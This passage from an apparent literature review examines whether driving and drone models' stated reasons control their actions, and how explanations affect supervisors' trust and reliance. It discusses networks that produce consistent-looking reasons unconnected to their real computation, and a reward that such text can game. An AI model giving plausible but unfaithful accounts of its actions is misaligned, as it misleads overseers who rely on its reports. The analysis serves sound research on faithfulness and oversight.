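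Alpamayo-1.5 is built on Cosmos-Reason-2, so training it to drive appears to have lowered its score by nearly 34 percentage points. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the drop came from rewarding the model for giving reasons consistent with its trajectory, because that reward favours explanations of ordinary driving over correct answers to unusual questions. OpenREAD, which was rewarded for correct answers regardless of its trajectory, lost only 2.3 points compared with the general-purpose model it came from. Their explanation is only a plausible guess, because they compared just three models and did not retrain any with a different reward.

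They also report that models with better answers did not drive better. The correlation between a model's score and its trajectory error was −0.1, but with only 13 models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. Comparing models also cannot show whether any one of them uses its own reasoning.

The benchmark's 1,000 counterfactual trajectories are more informative about that. In each, the model receives a changed premise, such as that the light had been red, and has to plan accordingly. ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases. Alpamayo-1.5's stayed the same in 34% and changed appropriately in 17%. The best model, WiseAD, changed its path appropriately in 49%. But the images still showed the original scene, so the models had to follow the text over their camera images, and it is questionable whether a car should do that.

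### Two results for Alpamayo-1.5

Like the KAIST study, Chembu and colleagues edited a model's reasons, but in a single scene, where a car is accelerating straight through a green light. They replaced the model's reason with each of five others, which called for caution because of a pedestrian, emergency braking at a red light, faster acceleration, a left turn and a right turn. If the text controlled the driving, the five paths should have diverged.

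Alpamayo-1.5's paths stayed close together even when the researchers hid both the images and the car's recent motion. OpenREAD's paths also stayed close together when it had the images, but spread apart without them. Chembu and colleagues conclude that Alpamayo's action expert never uses the stated reason, whereas the KAIST study found that the reason had effects of 14% to 19%.

The KAIST result deserves more weight. The KAIST team tested 349 events, repeated each test with three random seeds and subtracted the effect of paraphrasing. They also reinserted each model's own reason to check that their way of replacing text worked. Chembu and colleagues describe no such check for Alpamayo. A check is especially important when replacing the text has no effect, because a fault that kept the new sentences from reaching the action expert would also leave the paths unchanged. Their scene comes from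 a collection with annotated images half a second apart, while Alpamayo normally receives images a tenth of a second apart, which may also have affected its behaviour.

The two findings can both be correct. An average effect of 0.64 m could come from many scenes in which the text changes nothing and a few in which it changes a lot. The scene with a car already accelerating under a plainly visible green light is probably one of those in which the text changes nothing. If the replacement worked, this single scene shows that Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason does not always control its path.

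Neither study covers Alpamayo 2 Super. NVIDIA reports a reasoning score of 0.433 for it, compared with 0.414 for Alpamayo-1.5, and a trajectory error of 0.911 m, compared with 0.916 m. These tests compare the text and the path separately with recorded answers, so they cannot show whether one depends on the other. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.502 on the same reasoning test. A capable observer can evidently write better reasons for a drive than the model that plans it, so a high score is weak evidence of faithfulness.

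### Learning from a planner's own record

Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Drive*, attribute the weak link between a model's stated reasons and its actions to training labels that people or language models write after the drive. As a remedy, they propose taking the reasons from the records of rule-based planners, which contain the steps that actually led to each trajectory.

They used three planners in simulated traffic. The first follows the car ahead at a safe distance, and the second adds rules for changing lanes. The third generates several candidate paths, rejects the unsafe ones and picks the best remaining one. For each type of situation, they used the planner that had driven best in it. They then converted that planner's record into a short text with four parts: the scene, the active safety rule, the options it considered, and the decision. An invented example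 is: "The car is following a van at 12 m/s. The gap is 14 m and should be 20 m. Keeping speed fails the safety check, but braking gently passes. Brake gently."

A network with four billion parameters learned to write such texts, each followed by a trajectory, from about 77,500 examples in 520 scenarios. The table compares it with networks trained on the same trajectories with shorter reasons or none. A "miss" is a trajectory whose error exceeds a set limit.

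| Training text | Error over 3 seconds, three cameras | Misses, three cameras | Error over 3 seconds, eight cameras | Misses, eight cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 m | 8.30% | 0.54 m | 10.13% |
| Short reasons | 0.28 m | 6.90% | 0.27 m | 6.50% |
| Detailed reasons | 0.26 m | 6.40% | 0.26 m | 5.99% |

The improvement is large, and most of it came from the short reasons. However, the experiment ran entirely in simulation, and the test measured how closely the network copied the planners' paths, not how well it would drive if its own actions changed the traffic.

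Gao and colleagues describe the reasons as tied to the action "by construction". That is true of the planners, because the same calculation produces the record and the path. It may not be true of the network, which learned to produce both from camera images. The network could recognise a situation, copy the path a planner usually takes there, and write the kind of record that usually goes with it. The paper does not test for this by editing the reasons and checking whether the path changes. The method gives the network better reasons to learn from, but no one has yet shown that the network's own reasons are linked to its driving.

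### Rewarding consistency

Another remedy keeps the usual labels and rewards a model when its text and driving match. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) first compared Alpamayo before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator judged the model's stated reasons in 200 scenes. After the training, the model often planned better paths even where its reasons were no better or were worse.

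They then built a critic called Pinocchio, a vision-language model that checks five links between what a driving model sees and what it does:

- from the images to the description of the scene;
- from the description to the justification;
- from the justification to the stated decision;
- from the stated decision to the trajectory;
- from the justification directly to the trajectory.

For each link, the critic estimates the probability c that the two ends are consistent. The driving model's reward combines the accuracy of its path with the logarithms of the five probabilities:

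reward = −(average displacement error) + Σ log c

Keeping to the required format also earns a reward. If all five probabilities are 0.9, their logarithms add up to about −0.5. If a single broken link lowers one of them to 0.1, the sum falls to about −2.7.

The critic learned from labels from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had matched the majority of four human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the link. Foutter and colleagues trained the driving models on about 100,000 American scenes and tested them on about 20,000 German ones.

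| Training | All links consistent | Trajectory error |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 27.7% | 6.117 m |
| Reward for the trajectory | 43.4% | 4.169 m |
| Reward from a general vision-language model that compares reasons with expert ones | 57.5% | 4.282 m |
| Reward for the trajectory and from Pinocchio | 61.4% | 4.324 m |

Compared with rewarding the trajectory alone, Pinocchio raised consistency by 18 percentage points and increased the driving error by about 4%. Its lead over the general model's judgement was only four points. The general model did better at matching the text to the images, and Pinocchio did better at matching the trajectory to the text. Gemini also graded the final results, so Pinocchio's driving model had in effect been trained to produce outputs that Gemini would score highly. Some of the four-point lead could therefore reflect how Gemini tends to grade.

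The researchers expected consistent reasoning to help most in rare emergencies. They used Gemini to add hazards such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists to 66 German scenes, and then to judge whether each model's text and path responded to them.

| Model | Text responds | Path responds | Both respond and fit together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with Pinocchio | 18.2% | 31.8% | 7.6% |
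| Trained with the general model's judgement | 9.1% | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Trained for the trajectory only | 16.7% | 24.2% | 4.5% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 16.9% | 15.4% | 4.6% |

Foutter and colleagues describe the last column as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo-1.5, but that is five scenes compared with three, which could easily be chance. The path responded in 21 scenes compared with 10, which is a more substantial difference. None of the models had seen AI-generated images in training, so the low scores may partly reflect the artificial pictures. But in one scene with an added cyclist, Alpamayo-1.5 detected the hazard and wrote that it would yield, then steered without slowing down.

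### How consistent text can bypass the real computation

Foutter and colleagues prove that perfect consistency is necessary but not sufficient for the text to actually produce the action. If each step produces the next, an ideal critic will find every link consistent. But a network can also pass all five checks while computing the trajectory some other way.

The school car could state a reason that fits the scene and its action but did not cause the action. Suppose it approaches a school, detects the painted road marking and plans to slow down because of it. It also writes: "There are children near the road. They may run out. Slow down." The children are there, they are a good reason to slow down, and the car slows down. But on an unmarked road, the same car would drive past the children at full speed.

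Rewarding consistency does not prevent this, because a network can earn the reward either by making its driving follow its text or by learning to write text that fits the driving it would have produced anyway. The critic receives only the finished text and path, so it rewards both equally. Writing the text first does not prevent it either, since the network already has the images and can often predict its own path from them.

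The hazard scenes contain a sign of such a bypass. In the model trained with Pinocchio, the path responded to the hazard in 21 scenes and the text in only 12, so in at least nine scenes the path responded but the text did not. Some of those responses may have been coincidences, such as a car that was slowing down anyway, but in the other scenes information about the hazard must have reached the action expert or its equivalent by a route other than the written reason.

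Telling the two apart requires changing the text. Foutter and colleagues write the condition in Pearl's notation. If someone sets the stated decision to z′, the distribution of actions should be the one that z′ alone would produce:

p(a | do(z = z′), o) = p(a | z′)

Here a is the trajectory and o is what the model observes. If someone changes "keep lane" to "turn right", the car should turn right, and nothing in the images should restore the original plan. Taken literally, this requirement is too strict for driving, because the car still needs the images to find the road on the right. A workable version would require the edited decision to determine the manoeuvre, while still allowing the car to use the images to choose its exact path.

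Foutter and colleagues trained one comparison model with a reward based on swapping in other reasons, which is closer to this condition. Its reasoning was fully consistent in 43.9% of cases, hardly more than the 43.4% for the model trained only on its trajectory. That score does not show whether the training worked, because it measures how well the text and path fit together, not whether the path would follow a different text. The KAIST edits would measure that for both this model and the one trained with Pinocchio.

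## Explaining drones to the people who supervise them

Unlike a car passenger, someone who supervises search drones may have several vehicles to follow, mostly out of sight, and can overrule any of them. Agrawal, Cleland-Huang and Steghöfer (2020), in *Model-Driven Requirements for Humans-on-the-Loop Multi-UAV Missions*, describe DroneResponse, a system that the University of Notre Dame is developing with emergency services. Its operators can redirect a drone, confirm or reject a sighting, or change which decisions the drone may make alone. For example, a drone normally flies home when its battery is low, but the operator can forbid this while it is following a drowning person. Agrawal and colleagues want each explanation to include the information the drone had, its decision and the reason for it, so that an operator who disagrees knows what to change.

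Operators often cannot check a drone's explanation by looking at its video. From 100 m or more, a person covers only a few pixels, and a small drone's radio can carry only a fraction of one video stream, according to *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (2026). The operator may receive only the message "nobody found", which may be weak evidence that nobody is there. *AegisBench* (2026) tested three types of person detector on two sets of drone images, and in low light all three found none of the people present. Operators can also receive too many reports. In *UAV-SwarmAgent* (2026), a mission typically gave the operator 37 images to inspect, and in the wildfire scenario only a little over half of them showed the fire.

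Operators' workload also depends on what they have just been doing. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 34 people watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished in each clip, and people had to report its colour. When the number of drones fell slightly between clips, people tended to report more effort than if it had stayed the same. When it rose by eight, they made more mistakes. The task involved no explanations, but the results suggest that an operator may have little attention for an explanation just after a busy period.

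### Five missions and two levels of detail

*Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* (Agrawal and Cleland-Huang, 2021) tested how much to tell such an operator. The DroneResponse screen shows a map with the paths of four drones, each with its own colour, and a side panel with their status and video. Winikoff's search-and-rescue drone gave explanations in response to questions, but DroneResponse displays them automatically because an operator may have no time to ask.

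The first design gave the event, the drone's response and the reason, along with details such as changes in speed and altitude. For example, a drone that detected mist would fly lower and slower to see better. When 26 students from a drone software course reviewed recorded missions, 83% could not understand or check all the events that happened at once. The researchers then put a short label with the event and the response beside each drone on the map, and showed a larger box with video frames and flight details only when the drone's confidence was low.

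They tested the new design on 78 crowd workers with no drone experience, who each watched one recording, about 90 seconds long, of a simulated mission. Seven people with drone experience watched all five recordings. The video froze after a drone gave an explanation, and the viewers answered questions about the mission. The table gives the crowd workers' results. Workload is a median score based on their own ratings.

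| Video | What happened | Mission status reported correctly | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | A drone mistook an object for a person and followed it | 23% | 66 |
| V2 | A drone detected real mist and flew lower and slower | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| V3 | One drone reported mist that was not there, and another found a real person; short labels only | 39.5% | 86 |
| V4 | The same kinds of event as in V3, with detailed explanations | 32% | 84.5 |
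| V5 | One drone changed its route, and another failed to return home and asked the operator to take control | 49% | 74 |

With short labels, 64% of the crowd workers understood both events and both responses, compared with 48% who saw the detailed explanations. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that operators who have to act quickly need only the minimum. This is plausible, but the evidence is slight. If the groups were about equal in size, each had around 16 people, so the difference is two or three people, and the paper reports no significance test. The short labels also did not make the task feel easier. Only a quarter of the V4 group recognised that a drone had switched from searching to tracking, which is hard to reconcile with the 48%.

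The results for mistaken drones are more troubling. In V1, five of the seven experienced viewers believed the drone had found a person. Most of the crowd workers who watched V1 looked at the drone's video, or mentioned wanting to, so being able to check was not enough. When two drones reported events at once, only about 20% of the crowd workers looked at both videos.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang infer that explanations worsened *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions without question. Their experiment cannot establish this, because every video included explanations. Many V1 viewers also complained that they could not make out objects in the video, which may have made V1 harder.

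In V5, a blinking icon and the words "Needs Manual control" marked the drone that needed help. Six of the seven experienced viewers noticed the failure and would have taken over. A prominent request for one specific action therefore seems to work better than a description that the operator has to assess.

The paper recommends limiting an explanation to four pieces of information, because viewers correctly reported about four on average. It also recommends prioritizing decisions that are uncertain or could endanger the mission. This is early evidence from people who watched recordings and could not control anything, and the recordings never showed more than two events at once. In *Explainable Alerts for Drone Swarm-based Search and Rescue*, Andersen and Michaelsen studied how much detail to give people involved in the Danish emergency services, but their online study had only eight participants.

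### COGLE and the choice between two drones

COGLE (COmmon Ground Learning and Explanation) was a project at the research company PARC for DARPA, the US military's research agency. According to *Foundations of Explainable Knowledge-Enabled Systems* (2020), its original aim was to explain the policy a drone had learned by trial and error, using a vocabulary that people and software could share, and to help users anticipate what the drone would do.

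Stefik, Youngblood and Pirolli (2021), in *Explaining autonomous drones*, describe the task the project used. Simulated drones deliver supplies to field units in mountains, and the user has to decide which of two AI-controlled drones is better for each mission. The risks depend on the terrain, the drone's flight decisions and the goals of the mission. The team tried three forms of explanation:

- "What" explanations described in words how the two drones' actions on a mission differed.
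- "Why" explanations attributed the differences to what each drone was good or bad at, which the team had established through counterfactual experiments.
- "Where" explanations marked the risks on a map of the flight plan.

In one study, researchers gave people explanations after the decision and tested whether they learned to pick the better drone by themselves. The explanations had only a small effect. Stefik and colleagues point to the number of combinations the problem allows. For example, if missions could combine six kinds of terrain, four flight heights and five goals, there would be 120 combinations, and someone who had studied ten explained missions would have seen at most ten of them.

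The team concluded that explanations would be more useful before the decision, when they can help a person and an AI system choose a drone for the mission at hand. Explanations can do this much more easily, because the user doesn't have to generalise from them. This use also suits supervisors, who need to make decisions about a drone that is already in the air. But the team reached this view by reflecting on the project, and the small effect of later explanations is not evidence that earlier ones work. An explanation given before a decision can also persuade the user to accept a bad recommendation.

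### Language models and contrastive answers

The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is still limited. Researchers have built drones that produce reasons in words and have tested explanations on people doing related tasks, but none of the studies below measured whether explanations of flight decisions helped people supervise real drones.

The most informative experiment is in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, 2026). Fifty-seven people with experience of AI judged alerts from software that detects cyberattacks on drones. One group saw only the software's verdict. Another could consult a dashboard showing which measurements influenced the verdict and what would have changed it. The third could get the same information by chatting with a language model. Everyone judged the same 20 alerts, and the software was wrong about six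 of them.

| Measure | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the software | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first judgement when the software was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Both kinds of explanation improved people's decisions overall, but made them much more likely to abandon a correct judgement for a wrong one. The software alone would have been right 70% of the time, so people with the chat did barely better than if they had always accepted its verdict. Unlike Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's experiment, this one had a group without explanations, which makes it better evidence that explanations can increase automation bias. However, the participants were reviewing past incidents and had no aircraft to watch at the same time.

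Fluent explanations can also be wrong about the drone. *Trustworthy Language from Structured Evidence* (Trigg, 2026) used a language model to explain the decisions of a learned navigation policy. The explanations often read well but contained systematic errors, such as mishandling negative changes. If the distance to an obstacle changes by −3 m, the drone has moved closer, but an explanation that treats this as an increase implies that it has moved away. *FlightGPT* (2025) trains a drone navigation model to write out its reasoning before it acts. As with the driving models, writing the reasoning first does not show that it controls the movement.

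*Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) offers the closest parallel for contrastive answers, though it concerns ships. In its study, people supervised a ship's collision-avoidance system that compared its proposed manoeuvre with alternatives. Participants generally found the comparisons satisfying and helpful for understanding the system, but also reported more workload. One participant thought the comparisons could shorten reaction times in complex situations with several ships, but this is one person's opinion rather than a measured result.

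*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) tests explanations for teams of learned agents, though not specifically for drones. People answered significantly more questions correctly with these explanations than with those from a simpler method. The questions covered when agents would do something, why they had not done something else, and what they would do next.

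*Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (Cleland-Huang, Alarcon Granadeno and colleagues, 2025) has the most developed design for explaining drones' decisions during a search. When a drone finds a possible clue, a language model judges its relevance, proposes a change of plan and gives reasons that the operator can inspect. The model can be inconsistent: when a drone looking for a missing cyclist with a red bike found a blue one, the model called the find relevant in one answer and irrelevant in another. The software therefore asks the operator before it abandons a search strategy that is clearly the most promising. If no strategy stands out, the drones may switch between the leading ones but must notify the operator.

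In a simulated search, seven drones found a lost girl beside a lake after the software interpreted clues such as her doll and red hat. Each stage took the language model 30 to 45 seconds, so the five reasoning stages would take about two and a half to four minutes. Newer models may be faster than the one used, GPT-4o, but an operator with seconds to decide needs the software to prepare an explanation before the drone turns away. Cleland-Huang and colleagues did not test whether operators understood the reasons or made better decisions with them.

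### When a drone leaves its search area

This constructed example uses their formula to show what different answers are good for. Drone 3 is searching for a hiker around the place where someone last saw him. It has covered 80% of the area and detected nobody when another drone finds a red hat at a lake. Drone 3 leaves for the lakeshore, and the operator asks why.

The software gives each search strategy a probability of being the best way to find the hiker. It multiplies a strategy's probability by 1.8 for a strong clue such as the hat, and by 0.2 when searching 80% of the area has turned up nothing. It then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Three other strategies share the remaining probability, and none of them is ever the most probable.

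| Evidence counted | Area around last sighting | Lakeshore |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65% | 12% |
| Unsuccessful search only | 27% | 25% |
| Hat only | 59% | 20% |
| Both | 23% | 38% |

The goal answer is "To search the lakeshore, which is now more promising." It helps the operator judge whether the drone has the right priority. If a caller has just reported seeing the hiker near the original area, the operator can send the drone back without examining the hat or the search record.

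An answer based on observations would be "80% of the area searched, nobody detected. Red hat found at the lake." This answer helps her decide whether to trust the evidence. She can open the picture of the hat, or send a drone with a thermal camera over the area again.

The counterfactual answer is "Without the hat, drone 3 would have stayed." If the supervisor sees that the hat belongs to a child, she can reject the clue and send the drone back. Another counterfactual, "Finishing the area first would have delayed the lakeshore search by six minutes", would help her decide whether overruling the drone is worth the delay.

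The sentence about the hat is true, but she could wrongly take it to mean that the hat was the only reason. Without the unsuccessful search, the original area would still have led by 59% to 20%. If fading light had made half of the drone's images too dark to reveal a person, the drone would have properly searched only 40% of the area. In Cleland-Huang and colleagues' design, an unsuccessful search starts to count against a strategy only once about 60% of the area has been searched, so the drone should have stayed, even if the hat was the hiker's.

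## What explanations do for the people who receive them

The operator who reads "Without the hat, drone 3 would have stayed" may like the explanation and trust the drone more because of it, yet still make the wrong decision. Experiments on explanations measure several outcomes, and an explanation can improve one without improving the others. *Preference* is how much people like an explanation. *Understanding* is how well they can work out what the system does and why, which researchers can test by asking people to predict its next action. *Trust* is people's belief that the system works well. *Correct reliance* means accepting the system's decisions when they are right and overruling them when they are wrong.

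### Messages from a braking car

In an influential experiment published in 2015, Koo and colleagues tested spoken messages in a driving simulator with automatic braking. A "how" message described the action, as in "The car is braking", and a "why" message gave the reason, as in "Obstacle ahead". Drivers preferred the "why" messages and drove better with them than with "how" messages alone. They drove most safely when they heard both, but hearing both also gave them more negative feelings.

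*When2Talk* (2026), a paper on when an in-car assistant should speak, still summarises the research as showing that explaining why a vehicle acts can improve understanding and trust compared with only describing the action. It adds that people's reactions depend on their culture, the perceived risk, the difficulty of the driving, and the timing and correctness of the explanation. Later experiments have produced more mixed results.

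### Who broke the rules?

Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, tested understanding with a quiz. He divided 101 people in the UK into four groups at random and showed them picture sequences of a self-driving car turning left or merging. Some scenes were ordinary, while others involved near misses, collisions or emergency vehicles. Each group saw a different kind of caption:

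- "Why" captions gave the reason for the car's action.
- "Why not" captions gave the reason the car had not done something else.
- "What if" captions gave the outcome of an action, in the form "If we do this, that will happen."
- "What" captions only stated the action.

The quiz had 30 multiple-choice questions about scenes without captions. Ten asked who had broken a traffic rule, ten asked what the car would do next, and ten asked which statement best fitted the scene. Each group also rated its own captions.

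| Captions | Average quiz score (out of 30) | Average rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Why not | 20.2 | 3.34 |
| Why | 17.8 | 3.83 |
| What | 16.1 | 2.83 |
| What if | 15.5 | 3.25 |

The "why not" group did best on the quiz, but the "why" group gave its captions the highest ratings. A designer who relied only on the ratings would have chosen captions that were worse at teaching people how the car behaves.

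Winikoff summarises a 2021 paper by Omeiza and colleagues as finding that contrastive explanations helped people assign accountability for a collision or near miss, but did not improve their understanding compared with "why" explanations. Omeiza's thesis reports slightly more favourable results. The group given contrastive ("why not") explanations scored significantly higher on the whole quiz than the "what" and "what if" groups, but not significantly higher than the "why" group. It did better than all three at identifying who had broken a rule and at predicting the car's next action.

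The "why not" captions may have helped because they gave more information, rather than because they drew a contrast. Omeiza wrote the captions by hand from templates, and for collisions the "why not" template required more information than the "why" template. It included why the car was in the right, why it had not reacted in time, and an emphatic statement of the road rule. The pictures also contained invented road signs, so participants had to learn some of the rules from the captions. A caption that repeats a rule should help people see who broke it, whether or not it mentions an alternative. The "what" captions were also an imperfect baseline, because one of them, "We stopped to avoid a collision with the green vehicle", gives the purpose of stopping.

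Trust changed by about the same amount in all four groups, and mostly fell. This may have been a sensible reaction, since people had just seen the car in collisions and near misses.

### A full answer, a contrastive answer or none

Winikoff included a group that received no explanation, so his study could test whether explaining helps at all. He recruited 161 people online and excluded 30 who failed attention checks and 27 who gave inconsistent answers about trust. The remaining 104 had been randomly assigned to receive full, contrastive or no explanations, with about 35 in each group. They read about three situations involving a pancake-making robot and three involving a search-and-rescue drone, and rated their trust in both systems.

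| Explanation | Median trust in the robot (out of 5) | Median trust in the drone (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 3.5 | 3.67 |
| None | 3.33 | 3.5 |
| Full | 3.0 or 3.17 | 3.17 or 3.0 |

The paper is inconsistent about the order of the two medians for full explanations, but they are the lowest either way. People who received contrastive answers trusted both systems significantly more than those who received full ones. Neither group differed significantly from people who received no explanation, so the advantage of contrastive answers may be that they avoid the drawbacks of longer ones.

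Participants also judged whether the system had done what it should. In two of the six situations, people who had read a full explanation were significantly less positive than people who had read none. In one, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and in the other, the drone left to charge its battery after agreeing to guide a responder. Winikoff suspects that an explanation that is too long or complex can reduce confidence. He also cites a study by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations, perhaps because people already knew what was in them.

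Another possible weakness of the drone's explanation was the statement "I have not received any new requests", because the drone had just accepted one. The statement presumably meant that no further request had arrived, but a reader could easily think the drone had lost track of its task. Some doubt would be reasonable even without an explanation, because the drone had promised to help someone and then flown away.

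When all the participants compared contrastive and full answers, they preferred the contrastive one in two situations and the full one in two, with no significant preference in the others. The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the quality or level of detail of their explanations. People given contrastive answers felt they understood the system better than the other group did in only one of the six situations. With six independent tests, the chance of at least one such result by luck is about one in four.

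Trust also correlated with people's general attitude to technology, at 0.52 for the robot and 0.38 for the drone, so it depended partly on views they held before reading about either system.

Winikoff counts higher trust as a success because he treats both systems as trustworthy. But neither system made a clear mistake, so the experiment can't show whether explanations help people notice mistakes.

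### CEMA's explanations compared with people's

CEMA finds the causes of a car's actions by simulating other ways the traffic could have gone. To compare its explanations with human ones, Gyevnar and colleagues asked 54 people to explain driving videos in their own words and picked 25 high-quality answers for each of CEMA's four scenarios. They added five CEMA explanations per scenario, and another 200 people rated random selections from both sources on a five-point scale.

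CEMA's explanations scored 0.16 points higher on average than the human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Half of the raters saw CEMA's explanations in bold and were told that the car had generated them. The other raters did not know which explanations came from CEMA, and they rated CEMA's significantly higher than the human ones. This is a good result for an automatic method, although the human writers were members of the public, not driving experts.

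The evidence on trust is weaker. About half the raters answered nine questions about their trust in self-driving cars before seeing any explanations, and the rest answered them afterwards. Trust was higher in the second group, but only by about 0.11 points. For example, average agreement that the cars' decisions are predictable was 3.10 in the first group and 3.33 in the second, while agreement that the cars are reliable was 2.30 and 2.32. The reported analysis allowed for differences between the nine questions, but not for each person answering all nine, so the small increase may be less certain than it appears.

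This increase also cannot be credited to CEMA alone, because the people who answered afterwards had read both its explanations and human ones. Gyevnar and colleagues point out that trust was higher among people who rated CEMA's explanations highly, and depended little on how they rated the human ones. They suggest that CEMA's explanations may therefore be better at improving trust than human ones. But the pattern could also arise because people who already trust self-driving cars are more inclined to like a car's explanations.

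Trust remained low overall. Several participants said they would prefer the cars to drive more cautiously. CEMA's explanations often justified a manoeuvre by the time it saved, and a passenger who thinks safety should come first could understand such an explanation and trust the car less because of it.

### Goals, circumstances and "if" sentences

Gyevnar and colleagues used the HEADD dataset to study which types of explanation people prefer. The 54 writers each saw seven of 14 short driving videos and learned where the car was going. For each video, they responded to four requests:

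- describe what the car did;
- explain why it took these actions "over different actions to reach its goal";
- explain how the scenario influenced it;
- describe changes to the scenario that would make it act differently.

A separate group of 382 people rated 986 explanations given in answer to the last three requests. They rated detail, completeness and how satisfying the explanations were, and the researchers averaged these ratings into one quality score.

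Explanations that cited goals or circumstances scored higher than counterfactual ones, by small but statistically reliable margins (estimated effects of 0.09 for goals and 0.10 for circumstances). Quality varied far more within each type than between types. For a car that turned right and stopped at a crossing, one goal explanation scored 4.8 out of 5 because it mentioned both traffic law and the pedestrians' safety. Another, "It just followed the directions", was vague and scored 2.06. The best counterfactual example the paper gives for this scene scored 4.33, much higher than the vague goal explanation.

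Explanations also scored higher the more they seemed to be about the car's goals, whichever request the writer had answered. When the researchers considered several features together, this apparent focus on goals was the best predictor of quality. On its own, it had a correlation of 0.31 with satisfaction, about the same as the 0.32 for mentioning the road layout or traffic laws. Telling the writers that the vehicle was self-driving made no detectable difference to the ratings. People also mention purposes without being asked. They did so in 38% of the plain descriptions, for instance by stating that the car waited "to let" someone cross.

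Two features of the design may have favoured explanations by goals and circumstances. The raters, unlike the writers, did not know where the car was going, so they could learn something new from an explanation that mentioned its goal. The raters also judged every text as an explanation of why the car behaved as it did, but the people who wrote the counterfactual texts had been asked what changes would alter its behaviour. "If there were no pedestrians, the car could have sped up" is a good answer to that question, but it only hints at why the car stopped.

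The study measured trust in an unusual way, by asking whether an explanation helped people judge when to trust the car. Explanations by goals and by circumstances had at most a slight advantage on this measure. Gyevnar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the explanations people liked helped them predict what a car will do.

### Advice that is wrong three times in ten

The best recent driving experiments for measuring correct reliance are by Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability*. Participants directed a self-driving car through a simulated city on a seven-by-seven grid, choosing which way to go at each junction. A digital assistant suggested a direction and explained its suggestion, but about 30% of the time it recommended the opposite of the best route. Because of roadblocks,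 a wrong turn led to a U-turn or a much longer trip.

The explanation was a sentence, a picture with the important regions highlighted, or a decision tree (a diagram of yes-or-no conditions). Wrong advice came with a telltale sign, such as a reference to the weather, and the participants had practised spotting these signs.

In a study, 30 people each used an assistant that explained its advice with sentences, highlighted pictures and decision trees. They liked sentences best, and accepted significantly less wrong advice with sentences than with highlighted pictures. Decision trees were the slowest to read and the least popular, but people made significantly fewer consecutive mistakes with them. Silva and colleagues suggest that decision trees make it easier for people to see what went wrong and correct their idea of how the assistant works. People did not perform better with the form they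 preferred.

A follow-up study with 60 people tested ways of choosing the form for each person. One version of the software followed people's feedback about which forms they wanted to see. Another balanced this against the forms with which they had made the fewest mistakes. It picked a form at random, with probabilities given by

d_B = λ d_P + (1 − λ) d_T

Here d_P gives higher probabilities to the forms a person likes, and d_T to the forms that have helped the person choose correctly. A neural network predicted which way the person would turn. If it assigned a 90% probability to the best direction, λ was 0.9 and preference mattered most. If it assigned a 90% probability to a wrong direction, λ was 0.1.

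People gave more positive feedback during the task when the software simply followed their preferences, but they also accepted more wrong advice and took longer routes than with the balanced version. Giving people the explanations they ask for can therefore make their decisions worse. However, the balanced version did no better than always showing everyone sentences. It also requires information about the best turn, and an assistant with that information could use it to give correct advice.

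The participants were mostly university students, and the researchers wrote all the explanations themselves. The telltale signs are a more serious limitation. A passenger could learn to distrust any explanation that mentions the weather, but "It slows for children" is false of the school car and contains no such clue.

### A question, a sentence and a method

At first sight, these results conflict. Contrastive explanations did well in Omeiza's quiz and produced more trust than full ones in Winikoff's experiment, but people rated counterfactual explanations lowest in HEADD. Wording adds to the confusion, because the HEADD survey called counterfactual explanations "contrastive" to avoid jargon. The studies were about different things, which a lane change can illustrate:

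| | What it is | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive question | A request that names or implies a foil | "Why did you change lane rather than stay?" |
| Counterfactual sentence | A statement of what would have happened under another condition | "If the van had not slowed down, I would have stayed." |
| Counterfactual method | A way of finding an answer by examining alternatives | Simulating the traffic 100 times and comparing the results |

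Any of these can occur without the others. Winikoff's algorithm answers contrastive questions, but its answers, such as "because I do not have a mixer", contain no "if" and require no simulation. CEMA uses a counterfactual method, but most of its answers are plain statements such as "It will decrease the time to goal." Merhout and Inclezan also use a counterfactual method to explain why a vehicle chose road A, but their answer is the goal of saving time.

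HEADD provides evidence about one kind of counterfactual sentence, but none against contrastive questions or counterfactual methods. Its request for explanations by goals was contrastive, since it asked why the car took its actions "over different actions". Its counterfactual request asked for changed circumstances, rather than what would have happened if the car had acted differently, which is the kind of counterfactual that can convey a purpose.

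People sometimes prefer counterfactual sentences about circumstances. Gyevnar and colleagues describe an experiment in which Celar and Byrne showed people the decisions of a program that judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive. Participants were more satisfied with "If the person had drunk 3 units, they would be below the limit" than with a statement that drinking 5 units had put the person above it. Research of this kind has also found that counterfactual sentences help people predict a system's decisions. The program applied a simple rule, and the counterfactual sentence showed roughly where the limit was. Someone who has just seen a car stop for pedestrians learns much less from being told that it would have kept going if the road had been empty.

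Omeiza's "what if" captions, which had the worst quiz results, gave the consequences of an action, usually without a reason for it. By contrast, the counterfactual pictures that Zemni and colleagues showed people helped them predict a driving network's decisions. So the claim that counterfactual explanations improve understanding is too broad to be simply true or false.

### Liking, understanding, trusting and relying

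The experiments also measured different outcomes, and only Silva and colleagues measured correct reliance directly.

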